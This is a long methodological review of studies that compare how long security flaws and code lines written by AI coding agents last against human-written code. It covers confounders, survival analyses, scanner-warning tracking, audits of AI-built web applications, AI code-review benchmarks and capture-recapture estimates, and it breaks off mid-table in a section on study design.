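People find agents' flaws twice as fast as they found older human flaws of the same age, but they find newer human flaws just as fast as agents' flaws. The whole difference therefore comes from when the flaws were written, and a researcher who compared agents' flaws only with the older human ones would wrongly attribute it to the agents.

Matching the months but not the age of the flaws causes a different problem. A human-written flaw from 2016 that is still open in 2026 has survived ten years of searching, so it is probably harder to find than a typical new flaw. Agents' flaws will therefore again seem to end sooner.

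The repository has to match because agents and people may work on different kinds of projects. Suppose half of people's flaws are in a project like Chromium and half are in one like tcpdump, while agents' flaws are split 80% to 20% between the same two projects. Even if agents' and people's flaws last equally long within each project, people's flaws will last about 1,960 days on average and agents' about 1,240.

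Similarly, the mix of projects produced the overall differences that Alexopoulos and colleagues found between types of vulnerability. Across all projects, flaws from poor coding practice, such as division by zero, had the longest mean lifetime of six categories, at 1,761 days, but in Firefox they had the shortest, at about 750. The researchers found no significant differences between types within Linux, Chromium or Firefox.

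Matching this closely leaves few cases. Projects in the large GitHub sample averaged 3.3 vulnerabilities each over their whole histories, so many repositories won't have both an agent flaw and a human flaw from the same month, or even the same year. In OpenBSD 2.5, flaws found within six years had a strikingly short median lifetime of 445 days, but there were only five of them.

Another disadvantage of recent human code is that some of it is unmarked agent code. Code from 2015 avoids this problem, so it could serve as a second comparison group if researchers ignored vulnerabilities discovered after it reached the age of the agent code. Some evidence suggests that human code from different years is comparable. GitHub ran its own scanner on the commits of several thousand open-source projects and found that a line from 2020 was as likely to add a potential vulnerability as one from 2016. In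 *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and found that both programs became less vulnerable with time, but that newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

The tools used to find flaws in older human code were weaker, which biases the comparison toward making agents' flaws look shorter-lived. Better tools could therefore fully explain a result in which agents' flaws appeared to end sooner, but a result in which they lasted longer than people's flaws had at the same age would be much harder to dismiss.

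### How AI search changed the clock in 2026

That bias has probably become large. Epoch AI found a jump in vulnerability reports around April 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found that reports of bugs at least ten years old began to rise in July. Both findings suggest that searches for flaws of every age have become more thorough. A flaw that would otherwise have been found in 2030 may be found this year, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

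The average lifetime of repaired flaws can nevertheless rise at first. Suppose a project normally fixes ten flaws a month, five that are one year old and five that are five years old, for an average of three years. If an AI tool then finds 20 more that are twelve years old, and the project fixes those too, that month's average rises to nine years. Once the old flaws are cleared and the tool begins catching new ones within weeks, the average falls well below three years. Both changes can happen even if people write code the same way as before.

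Agent-written code is too new to contain twelve-year-old flaws, so only the human average can jump in this way. A study that compared all the flaws fixed in the second half of 2026 would therefore make human flaws look unusually persistent, at a time when searchers had become better at finding them.

Fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, is a precedent. Modern fuzzing tools spread through open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected flaw lifetimes to rise briefly as the tools found old flaws, then drop considerably. They compared Linux's memory-related flaws, which fuzzers are best at finding, with its other flaws up to 2020, and saw neither the rise nor the drop.

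One explanation is that the search never finished. A project to fuzz Linux's USB code reported one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, after its tools had improved. Two of the five longest-lived flaws with known dates were in USB drivers, and both had lasted around 5,000 days when the fuzzer syzkaller found them. Likewise, each new AI model may find old flaws that the previous one missed. If so, there will be no settled period after 2026 in which lifetimes from different years are comparable.

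The other explanation is that most of the discoveries never entered the data. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs that syzkaller found, but most of them had no CVE number, sometimes because the fix came before the next release. Quick discoveries are therefore especially likely to be missing. If an AI reviewer finds a flaw in an agent's code two days after the merge and the maintainers fix it without an advisory, a study based on advisories will miss one of the project's shortest flaw lifetimes.

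Faster discovery can also lengthen the wait for a repair. Suppose a project's maintainers can fix ten vulnerabilities a month and usually receive eight reports. If AI tools raise the number to 30 a month, 120 reports will be waiting after six months, and a new report will wait about a year if the maintainers take them in order.

Code lifetime could then hide the improvement. If flaws used to go unnoticed for 24 months and take one month to fix, they lasted 25 months. If they now go unnoticed for 12 months and wait 12 more for a fix, they last 24. The unnoticed time has halved, but the interval between the introducing and fixing commits has hardly changed. Somebody also now knows about the flaw for half of that interval, which changes the situation for users.

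Earlier repair times give a baseline for detecting such a backlog. In the data of Przymus and colleagues, which end in 2022, about 20% of repairs took more than 150 days from the first public sign of the CVE. The median was 68 days in projects with more than 1,000 authors and 24 to 28 days in smaller ones. Lbath and colleagues found that the Zero Day Initiative's median time from report to released fix was stable at roughly 100 days through 2026, so there is no sign of a backlog so far. But that median includes a report only after the vendor releases a fix, so this year's longest waits would not yet appear in it.

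## Following agent code forward from the day it was merged

On the day a pull request is merged, researchers can list everything it adds, either as lines of code or as scanner warnings, and later check what became of each item. This avoids the truncation that comes with tracing backwards from fixes. Items still present when the study ends stay in the data as censored observations, so standard survival methods work as intended.

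When agent code is merged, nobody knows all the vulnerabilities it contains. Suppose a pull request adds 1,000 lines, one of which has an unnoticed flaw. If later commits change 200 of those lines within six months, a researcher can correctly report that 80% survived. That figure doesn't show whether the flawed line was changed or, if it was, whether the change removed the flaw.

### How long agents' lines stay unchanged

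In the revised version of *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. They tested the idea that agent code is "disposable", meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon have to change or delete it. The idea came from a report by GitClear, a code analysis company, which found that as AI assistants spread, developers were changing more of their code within two weeks of writing it.

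Developers merged the code between December 2024 and July 2025, and the researchers followed it until 31 December 2025, so they observed every line for at least five months. They ran git blame in reverse, which starts from the merge and finds the last version that still contains a line. They used a Cox model to compare agents' lines only with people's lines in the same repository.

By the end, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so an agent's line that was still unchanged was about 17% less likely to change at any given moment than a person's. These figures weight every pull request equally, however many lines it added. When every line was weighted equally instead, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, which includes 1.

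The researchers use an invented example to show why weighting matters. A repository has 100 pull requests written by people. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody ever changes them. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

Weighting every pull request equally describes a typical contribution, which may help a maintainer decide how carefully to review agents' work. Weighting every line equally is more suitable for studying how long flaws last, because if flaws are spread evenly over the code, a pull request with 10,000 lines contains about 1,000 times as many as one with 10 lines. The equal-line result shows no clear difference between agents and people.

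The difference also depended on how long the code had been in the project. With pull requests weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days after the merge, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Developers changed agents' code no faster in the first two weeks, so it was not disposable in GitClear's sense.

The later gap may be due more to when the code was merged than to who wrote it. The supervised assistants, mainly Copilot and Codex, accounted for the overall difference. Their hazard ratio was 0.76, while Devin's was 0.95. But the median merge date was 18 June 2025 for the assistants' pull requests and 9 April for people's, so code from the two groups reached the same age in different months. When the researchers compared code from the same repository and merge month, the assistants' hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.24. Only 128 of the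 657 combinations of repository and month contained code from both groups, too few to detect a moderate difference.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

Other studies of this question disagree. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that code written by people lasts longer than code written by any agent they studied, while Kraishan found that developers change some agents' code less often than people's. Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. They varied nine choices and combined most of them into 88 analyses, half for Devin and half for the supervised assistants.

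The table shows how individual analysis choices changed the hazard ratio. Unless otherwise noted, the analysis compares code across all repositories, counts each line once, and leaves out generated files and third-party code copied into the project.

| Choice | Devin | Supervised assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Generated and copied files: kept / left out | 0.39 / 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.89 |
| Lines followed: all / at most 100 per file and 20 files per pull request | 0.90 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 0.67 |
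| Tracking, on those sampled lines: by content / by line number | 1.29 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
| What counts once: line / pull request / block of adjacent lines | 0.90 / 1.19 / 1.56 | 0.89 / 0.72 / 0.83 |
| Edits that count: all / only those that change the code's structure | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| Comparison: across repositories / within them | 0.90 / 1.06 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Minimum follow-up: five months / eight months | 0.90 / 1.70 | Too few old pull requests |

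Generated files affected the results most. Projects rebuild such files automatically, which replaces all their lines at once. About 96% of the generated and copied lines came from people's pull requests, and most of those lines were in a single file. With these lines included, 46.5% of people's code had changed, compared with 25.0% without them, which made agents' code seem to last much longer than people's.

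Tracking by line number was inaccurate. If a programmer adds a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one, and a tracker that looks in the old position finds different text. One of the researchers checked the histories of 300 lines by hand and found that only 35.9% of the changes reported by the line-number tracker had happened, compared with 98.7% of those reported by the tracker that followed each line's content through moves and renames.

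Most of the other variation in Devin's results comes from one pull request to pdfme, a project for generating PDF files. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin code in the study, and later commits changed only 4.8% of them. Removing this pull request raised Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Several other analysis choices also change how much it counts. Sampling reduces its weight, as does counting each pull request or block once, and requiring eight months of follow-up excludes it because it was too recent.

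The method of calculating uncertainty mattered even more for Devin. Lines in the same repository often change together, for instance when someone reformats a folder, so a thousand lines provide much less information than a thousand independent cases. Treating Devin's lines as independent made the confidence interval about 50 times too narrow. Under that assumption, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin with people across repositories showed that developers changed Devin's code significantly sooner. Only 3 did when the calculation allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. When the researchers randomly shuffled the author labels on the pull requests, they got at least 3 such results in about a third of their attempts.

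None of the 22 Devin analyses found a difference within repositories. But only 31 repositories had both Devin's and people's code, and the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if developers changed one kind of code at more than three times the rate of the other. It would probably have missed a twofold difference.

The result for the supervised assistants was more stable. Their code lasted significantly longer than people's code in 13 of 22 analyses across repositories and 11 of 22 within them. When the labels were shuffled, that many significant results appeared less than 1% of the time. One analysis, which used the inaccurate line-number tracker, showed the opposite. Among the individual assistants, only Copilot's code clearly lasted longer than people's in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 0.65.

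Unmarked but detectable agent code in the human group probably doesn't explain these results. The researchers examined a sample of 200 pull requests that the dataset lists as human and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI that the dataset had missed. Correcting for that share with the formula for unmarked code would change a hazard ratio of 0.83 only to 0.82. AI use that left no trace could have a larger effect.

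### Sound code and unexamined code

A line may stay unchanged because it works well or because nobody has looked at it, and survival curves look the same in both cases. The 36,537 lines in pdfme, for example, could be well engineered, or they could have gone unread since the merge.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues classified the commits that changed agents' and people's code to look for signs of hidden defects. They reasoned that if agents' code lasted only because its defects took longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes it eventually received. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's. The researchers did not treat this small difference as evidence of hidden defects.

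This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary bugs that people notice within a year, but it is little evidence about vulnerabilities, many of which take years to find. Vulnerabilities couldn't be examined separately because the study combined security work and testing in one category, which made up 3.9% of the changes to agents' code and 3.5% of the changes to people's code.

The study also suggests that whether code changes depends heavily on the size of its file and how often that file has changed recently. The researchers tried to predict which files in agents' pull requests would change again. One set of models used the words in the code, and a simpler model used only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months. They scored each model by how often it ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The word-based models scored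 about 0.70 and the simpler one 0.78.

A vulnerability will usually appear to last longer in a rarely edited file than in a frequently edited one, whoever wrote it. If developers give agents self-contained jobs in new files, agents' lines will tend to last longer for that reason alone. In the later re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that lines in files created by the same pull request had a hazard ratio of 0.57 compared with other lines, and that the supervised assistants wrote more of these lines than people did. Adjusting for file type and history moved the assistants' hazard ratio within repositories only from about 0.81 to 0.84, so these file differences explain a small part of the result.

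### Counting only bug fixes and security fixes

Researchers can study vulnerabilities more directly by recording why each line changed. Xia and Miller did this for code merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They also ran Semgrep before and after each commit to count the security warnings it introduced.

| Outcome | Agents' code relative to people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
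| Any change to a line | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Change by a bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Change by a security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| New Semgrep warnings per line | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| New severe Semgrep warnings per line | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |

The first three figures are hazard ratios, and the last two compare how often warnings entered the code. Overall, developers changed agents' lines about as often as people's, but they changed agents' lines more often to fix bugs. Within 180 days of the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The rate of security fixes was also higher for agents' lines, but the interval runs from 18% below the rate for people's lines to 75% above it.

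Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. Khosravani and Mockus's census counted only fixes made by people, so in projects like these it would leave out those fixes.

Projects also varied greatly. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review, the rate at which agents' lines were changed, relative to people's, was about 6% higher. Maintainers in these projects may be fixing problems after the merge that reviewers elsewhere catch earlier. If so, a high rate of change partly reflects when code is checked, and a project that never checks its code, before or after merging, would have the lowest rate.

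The bug-fix result is not settled. If agents' code is changed 1.11 times as often as human code, and changed to fix bugs 1.51 times as often, bug fixes should make up roughly 1.4 times as large a share of its changes. Rahman and colleagues found no such difference in their own data. They had three language models classify 5,303 commits and, after correcting for the models' errors, found that bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed each group's code, whether it was written by supervised assistants, Devin or people.

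The two studies cover different projects and classify commits differently. Xia and Miller also count a bug fix that changes 100 lines 100 times, while Rahman and colleagues count it once. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they too found no significant difference in changes overall, but the result for bug fixes depended on the classifier.

One commit in the data, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Keyword rules would classify it as a bug fix because the message starts with "fix", adding 128 bug-fix events to Devin's record. Two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to working code.

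Keyword rules agreed poorly with a researcher's hand labels for 618 commits, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. The language models scored about 0.70, close to the 0.68 between two people. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model only for unclear cases. They report a kappa of 0.94, but from just 100 commits that one of them had labelled.

Among the 618 commits labelled by hand, bug fixes were more common in the supervised assistants' code (28.1%) than in people's (21.1%). Labels from the language models showed a similar gap in the same commits but none in the thousands that nobody had labelled by hand, so the gap may be due to chance in the sampling.

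### Security fixes that line tracking misses

The security-fix rate has other problems, some caused by the same features of Git that make SZZ fail. A fix that only adds code doesn't change any existing lines, so in the permission-check example, Xia and Miller's method would record that all the agent's lines survived without a security fix. If agents omit checks more often than people do, their security-fix rate will look too low.

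A harmless edit also restarts the measurement, as it does with last-change blame. In the query example, if a person renamed the database table, this method would record the agent's line as ending at that edit and count the later security fix as the end of the person's line.

The number of security fixes counted also depends on how commits are classified. A commit that repairs a vulnerability and tidies up 40 other lines adds 41 security-fix events. If maintainers repair a vulnerability without mentioning security, the same method will probably count the repair as an ordinary bug fix.

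### From a fix rate to the speed of fixing each flaw

Suppose all these problems were solved and the ratio of 1.20 were exact. It still wouldn't show whether agents' flaws last longer or shorter than people's. As with the Vibe Security Radar's count, the number can be high because maintainers find flaws sooner or because there are more of them to find:

security fixes per line = flaws per line × speed of fixing each flaw

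Dividing the agent-to-human ratio of fixes, 1.20, by the ratio of flaws gives the speed at which agents' flaws were fixed relative to people's. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities each group wrote, but Xia and Miller's Semgrep counts offer two rough substitutes. If agents wrote 1.14 times as many flaws per line, their flaws were fixed about 1.05 times as fast (1.20 / 1.14). If they wrote 1.51 times as many, as the severe warnings suggest, their flaws were fixed about 0.79 times as fast (1.20 / 1.51).

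The next table shows an example of this for a million lines of code from each group, assuming that people's code has 100 flaws and that maintainers fix two of them a month.

| | People | Agents, if flaws follow all warnings | Agents, if flaws follow severe warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws per million lines | 100 | 114 | 151 |
| Fixes per month | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Share of flaws fixed each month | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
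| Relative speed | 1 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Relative speed at the ends of the interval | | 0.72 to 1.54 | 0.54 to 1.16 |

If the monthly rates stayed constant, people's flaws would last 50 months on average. Agents' flaws would last about 48 months on the first assumption about warnings and 63 on the second. Given the interval around 1.20, the average for agents' flaws could be anywhere from 33 to 92 months. They could therefore disappear considerably sooner than people's flaws or last nearly twice as long.

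The true uncertainty is larger, because warnings are a poor measure of vulnerabilities. Agents may write more harmless code that matches a suspicious pattern. They would then have written fewer real flaws than we would estimate from warnings, and the relative speed would be higher. They may also make more mistakes that Semgrep can't detect, such as missing permission checks, which would make the relative speed lower. If agents wrote twice as many flaws per line as people, the relative speed would be 0.60.

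The same reasoning applies to the bug-fix ratio of 1.51. Taken alone, it could mean that agents write 51% more bugs, that people notice agents' bugs 51% sooner, or some combination of the two.

### Following scanner warnings instead of lines

Following each warning from the commit that introduced it removes one of these ambiguities, because the number of warnings is known from the start. Liu and colleagues did this in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* for the 302,600 commits they had attributed to AI tools. The latest version covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, from 6,299 repositories.

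The researchers scanned each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it appeared only in the second scan and was on a line the commit had changed. They then scanned the latest version of the repository and looked for the same warning next to similar code.

They found 484,366 new warnings, of which 22,687 concerned security. The most common security rule, with 8,677 warnings, flagged file paths that a visitor might be able to manipulate, the type of flaw in the download example. The AI tools' commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

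How long the flaws lasted varied widely. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot added a database query that included a table name supplied by the user, which could have allowed SQL injection. The query stayed for several weeks until a maintainer reorganised the code and removed it. In December 2024, Devin added a web request to a search tool without setting a time limit, so the program could hang indefinitely if the server didn't respond. That code was still there when the researchers checked.

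They could check the later status of 464,900 warnings and found that 105,364, or 22.7%, were still present.

| Time since the commit | Warnings | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of warnings still present is about the same for the oldest warnings as for the newest. This is not a survival curve. If the four groups were alike, the share could only fall with age, because older warnings have had longer to disappear. One possible reason it doesn't fall is that most warnings disappear within weeks and the rest stay for a long time. Another is that the groups contain different kinds of code. Commits that introduced any warnings introduced 17.5 each on average, so a few large commits could shift a whole group, as the pdfme pull request did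 for Devin's lines.

Some of the warnings may never have reached users. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers searched every branch of each repository, including unmerged work. If an agent introduced a warning on a branch and a reviewer removed it before the merge, the researchers would have counted it as introduced and quickly resolved. This could help explain why nearly 80% of the newest warnings were already gone. To measure how long warnings persist in deployed code, researchers would have to count from the date of the merge.

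The survival rates also combine security warnings with all other warnings. Code smells, which are signs of untidy code such as unused variables, made up 89.3% of the warnings, so the 22.7% survival rate mainly describes them. That rate is consistent with almost any survival rate for security warnings. If all the security warnings had survived, the rate for the other warnings would be about 19%, and if none had, it would be about 24%. Neither version of the paper's summary of results gives a separate survival rate for security warnings.

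### Correcting the 22.7%

Matching old warnings to new ones also produces errors. Liu and colleagues checked 99 warnings by hand and report that the matching was 84.8% accurate in deciding whether each was still present, with a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 81.2%.

| | Really still present | Really gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 39 | 6 | 45 |
| Software did not find it | 9 | 45 | 54 |
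| Total | 48 | 51 | 99 |

This table offers two ways to correct the 22.7%, and they give very different answers. For every 1,000 warnings, the software reports 227 as still present and 773 as gone.

One way to estimate how many warnings survived is to assume that the software's reports are as accurate in the full data as in the sample. In the sample, 39 of the 45 warnings reported as present were still there, as were 9 of the 54 reported as gone. At those rates, 197 of the 227 warnings reported as present in the full data would have survived, along with 129 of the 773 reported as gone. That is 326 of 1,000 warnings, or about 33%.

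The other way is to assume that the software handles each kind of warning as well as it did in the sample. There, it found 39 of the 48 surviving warnings, or 81%, and wrongly reported 6 of the 51 removed ones as present, or 12%. If *p* is the true share that survived, then:

0.227 = 0.8125*p* + 0.1176(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.157, or about 16%. Out of 1,000 warnings, 157 would have survived, and the software would have reported 128 of those as present. It would also have wrongly reported 99 of the 843 removed warnings as present, for a total of 227.

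The answers differ because surviving warnings were much more common in the sample than in the full data. The software reported 45% of the sampled warnings as still present, twice the share in the full data. When fewer warnings survive, the software has more removed warnings that it can wrongly report as present, so a larger share of those reports are false. On the second calculation, only 56% of the 227 would be correct, compared with 87% in the sample.

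The 33% estimate would be right if the researchers had chosen a set number of warnings with each label. For the 16% estimate to be right, the software's mistakes would have to depend only on whether a warning had survived, for example because it misses a fixed share of surviving warnings after the surrounding code changes. The researchers report only that they drew the warnings at random from commits whose attribution they had already checked.

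That procedure may also explain why the sample was so unusual. Only about 9% of the commits in the full data introduced any warnings. If the researchers used only the 99 commits they had checked for attribution, the 99 warnings may have come from about nine commits. Warnings from the same commit often share a file and disappear together, so the sample would contain much less information than 99 independent warnings would, and the error rates could be quite inaccurate.

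A warning can disappear without anyone fixing the flaw. Liu and colleagues count a warning as resolved if its file was deleted or completely rewritten, but a rewritten file can contain the same weakness in a form that the scanner doesn't match. On the other hand, 14 of the 99 sampled warnings were false alarms, which developers may have had good reason to leave alone.

The study also has no human group to compare the survival rate with. Xia and Miller have a human group, but they counted warnings only when commits introduced them and did not follow each warning afterwards.

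## Designing a study that could answer the question

To find out whether vulnerabilities written by agents go unnoticed longer than those written by people, researchers would have to follow real vulnerabilities of both kinds from the time the code is merged. No study so far has done this, but researchers have tried most of the necessary methods separately. A full study would have six steps.

| Step | Problem it solves | What it costs |
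|---|---|---|
| 1. Record who wrote each line at the time of writing | Unmarked agent code in the human group | Projects must install logging, and developers who know about it may work differently |
| 2. Enrol agents' and people's changes from the same repository and month | Differences in age, scrutiny and search tools | Many repositories drop out because they lack one of the groups |
| 3. Link each change to releases and deployments | Flaws that never reached users | Operators must share private records |
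| 4. Search both groups' code with the same methods at set ages | Undiscovered flaws, which a study of fixes leaves out | Computing time and many false reports |
| 5. Confirm every finding | Harmless warnings counted as vulnerabilities | Experts' time |
| 6. Date discovery and repair separately | Slow repairs that look like late discoveries | Maintainers must share private reports |

### Recording authorship and matching the changes

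The log in step 1 should come from the coding tools. Each time an agent edits a file or a programmer accepts a suggestion, the tool would record the time, the file and the new lines. If the project keeps this log outside Git, a squash merge can't erase it. The log would also show when a person rewrote an agent's line before the merge, and such lines need their own category. The log would miss code that a developer pasted from a chat window, so researchers should also ask developers how they wrote a random sample of recent changes.

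Researchers should enrol changes when they are merged, before anyone knows which ones contain flaws. They would match each change written by an agent with one written by a person, of similar size and purpose and from the same repository and month. Some differences would remain, because developers decide which tasks to give to agents. A project could remove those differences by randomly assigning each task to an agent or a person, though few projects would accept this for important work.

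Researchers would use a website operator's deployment log to find when each commit went live. For a library, they would use the release date and estimate when users installed that version.

### An audit of deployed applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) carried out much of steps 4 and 5, though only for agents' code. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds applications from a user's description, and found 74,800 repositories. After removing very small and very large projects and those that weren't applications, they kept the ones where AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. Only 984 of those (11.3%) had a working public deployment, and they audited a random 200 of the 984.

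Two coding agents audited each application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from 800 audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| After an agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each flaw | 1,287 |
| After two researchers independently confirmed each flaw | 1,186 |

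The confirmed flaws were in 182 of the 200 applications, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. The most common type, broken access control (such as a missing permission check), affected 64% of the applications. SZZ often misses such flaws, but a direct search can find them before anyone has written a fix.

The search took 128 hours of computing and 2.85 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. That is about 39 minutes and 14 million tokens per application.

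The audit had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether applications written by people would have been safer. Deng and colleagues also observed the flaws at only one point in time. They examined the commits that introduced the flaws, so they could calculate each flaw's age, but not how much longer it would last. The sample is also left-truncated, because it excludes flaws removed before the audit. If researchers returned later to see which flaws were gone, they would have to count each flaw only from its age at the audit.

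### Testing the search on known flaws

Even a thorough audit may miss many flaws. To measure how many, researchers need code whose flaws they already know.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, built such a test from nine C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They started from vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed between January 2025 and June 2026, and an AI agent traced each one to the change that introduced it. In most cases, the researchers tried the same attack on three versions of the code. The attack had to fail before the change, succeed after it and fail again after the repair. Automatic checks, mainly of this kind, confirmed 217 of the 265 cases, and people judged the other 48.

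Eight models then reviewed each change as if it were waiting to be merged, with no hint about the flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The table shows five of the models and the combined result.

| Reviewer | Flaws found, of 265 | Share found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
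| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 |
| All eight models together | 242 | 91.3% | |

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. A study that counted any warning in the right file as a discovery would greatly overstate how many flaws it had found.

The models found about 70% of flaws whose cause was in one file, but only 39% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. They also found memory errors more often than logic errors (73% against 52%). Using the same tool on agents' and people's code therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If agents' flaws are spread over more files, the tool will find a smaller share of them.

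The benchmark can't show how large this bias would be, because it doesn't separate agents' changes from people's. It also leaves out changes of more than 30 files or 2,000 lines, which would include some of the largest agent commits. Researchers could measure the bias by planting known flaws in private copies of both groups' code and counting how many the search finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes planting flaws as a way to test human security testers.

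### Estimating the flaws that two searches both miss

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method is called capture-recapture. In software, each search for flaws is a catch, and a flaw that both searches find is a marked fish. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, give the basic formula:

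estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose one search of a project finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 flaws turn up in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws in the project, there are about 50 in total. Together the searches found 46 different flaws, so both missed about 4.

This works only if the flaws found by one search are no more or less likely than the rest to be found by the other. Suppose the project also has 50 missing permission checks that neither search can detect. The searches would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50, although the true total is 100.

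Data from Yang and colleagues can be used to test the formula on code with a known number of flaws. They ran GPT-5.6 sol on its own and inside Codex Security, OpenAI's security review tool. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 on its own and inside a security review system from Anthropic, which completed 260 of the cases.

| Two searches | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
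|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol alone; inside Codex Security | 148 | 126 | 117 | 159 | 265 |
| GPT-5.6 sol; GPT-6 sol | 148 | 202 | 144 | 208 | 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone; inside Anthropic's system | 192 | 212 | 181 | 225 | 260 |

In all three cases, the formula implies that the two searches missed about 2 flaws between them. They really missed 108, 59 and 37.

These pairs are closely related, but using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, whereas fewer than one such flaw would be expected if their misses were independent. More searches generally help. Briand and colleagues tested the method on people inspecting requirements documents and found that estimates from fewer than four inspectors were inaccurate and usually too low. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but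 no version can count flaws that no search can find.

The searches should therefore be as different as possible, for example one run by an AI agent, one by a conventional scanner and one by a human tester. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells a scanner, Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the SQL injection flaws the scanner had reported but none of the cross-site request forgery flaws, which let another website send commands in a logged-in user's name. Since the scanner's findings were the answer key, the benchmark can't show what the scanner missed.

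Deng and colleagues compared their audit with the work of two security researchers, who reviewed 20 repositories without seeing the audit's results. The researchers found nothing that the tools had missed, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the miss rate is probably below 15%. That limit is based on the number of repositories, so it applies to the share of repositories where such reviewers would find something new. The share of flaws missed could be higher. The audit also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application used for training.

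Errors in matching findings can push the estimate the other way. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. If researchers failed to match 6 of the 24 shared flaws in the small example, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 67. The number of flaws must also stay the same between searches, so both searches should use the same frozen copy of the code.

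### Confirming findings and dating their discovery

The people who confirm the findings shouldn't know who wrote the code, because someone who expects agents to write insecure code may accept a doubtful report more readily. They should also test attacks on a private copy of the software. Deng and colleagues sent harmless test requests to the live websites, which could alert an operator to the flaw and shorten the time it goes unnoticed.

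*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends reporting the number of raw findings, the number left after merging duplicates, and the number accepted, along with the cost and the time spent on validation. Reporting these separately for agents' code and people's code would show whether reviewers rejected many more findings about the agents' code.

For step 6, maintainers would record the day they first learned of each flaw, even if they learned of it privately, and the day they merged the fix. If a website's operator keeps access logs, researchers can also search them for earlier requests that exploited the flaw. Without such logs, the study would measure only how long defenders took to notice the flaw.

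### Reporting live flaws without spoiling the data

Researchers who find a live vulnerability should report it, but doing so ends the unnoticed period they were trying to measure. Deng and colleagues don't describe telling the owners of the applications they audited, and a longer study would have to address whether to tell them.

One solution is to search for flaws at the end of the follow-up instead of the beginning. Researchers would save a copy of each change when it was merged and randomly divide the repositories into four groups, to be searched after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. They would search the saved copies for flaws, then use each project's records to find out what had happened to each flaw. The next table shows three invented flaws from the 12-month group.

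| What the records show | What the study records |
|---|---|
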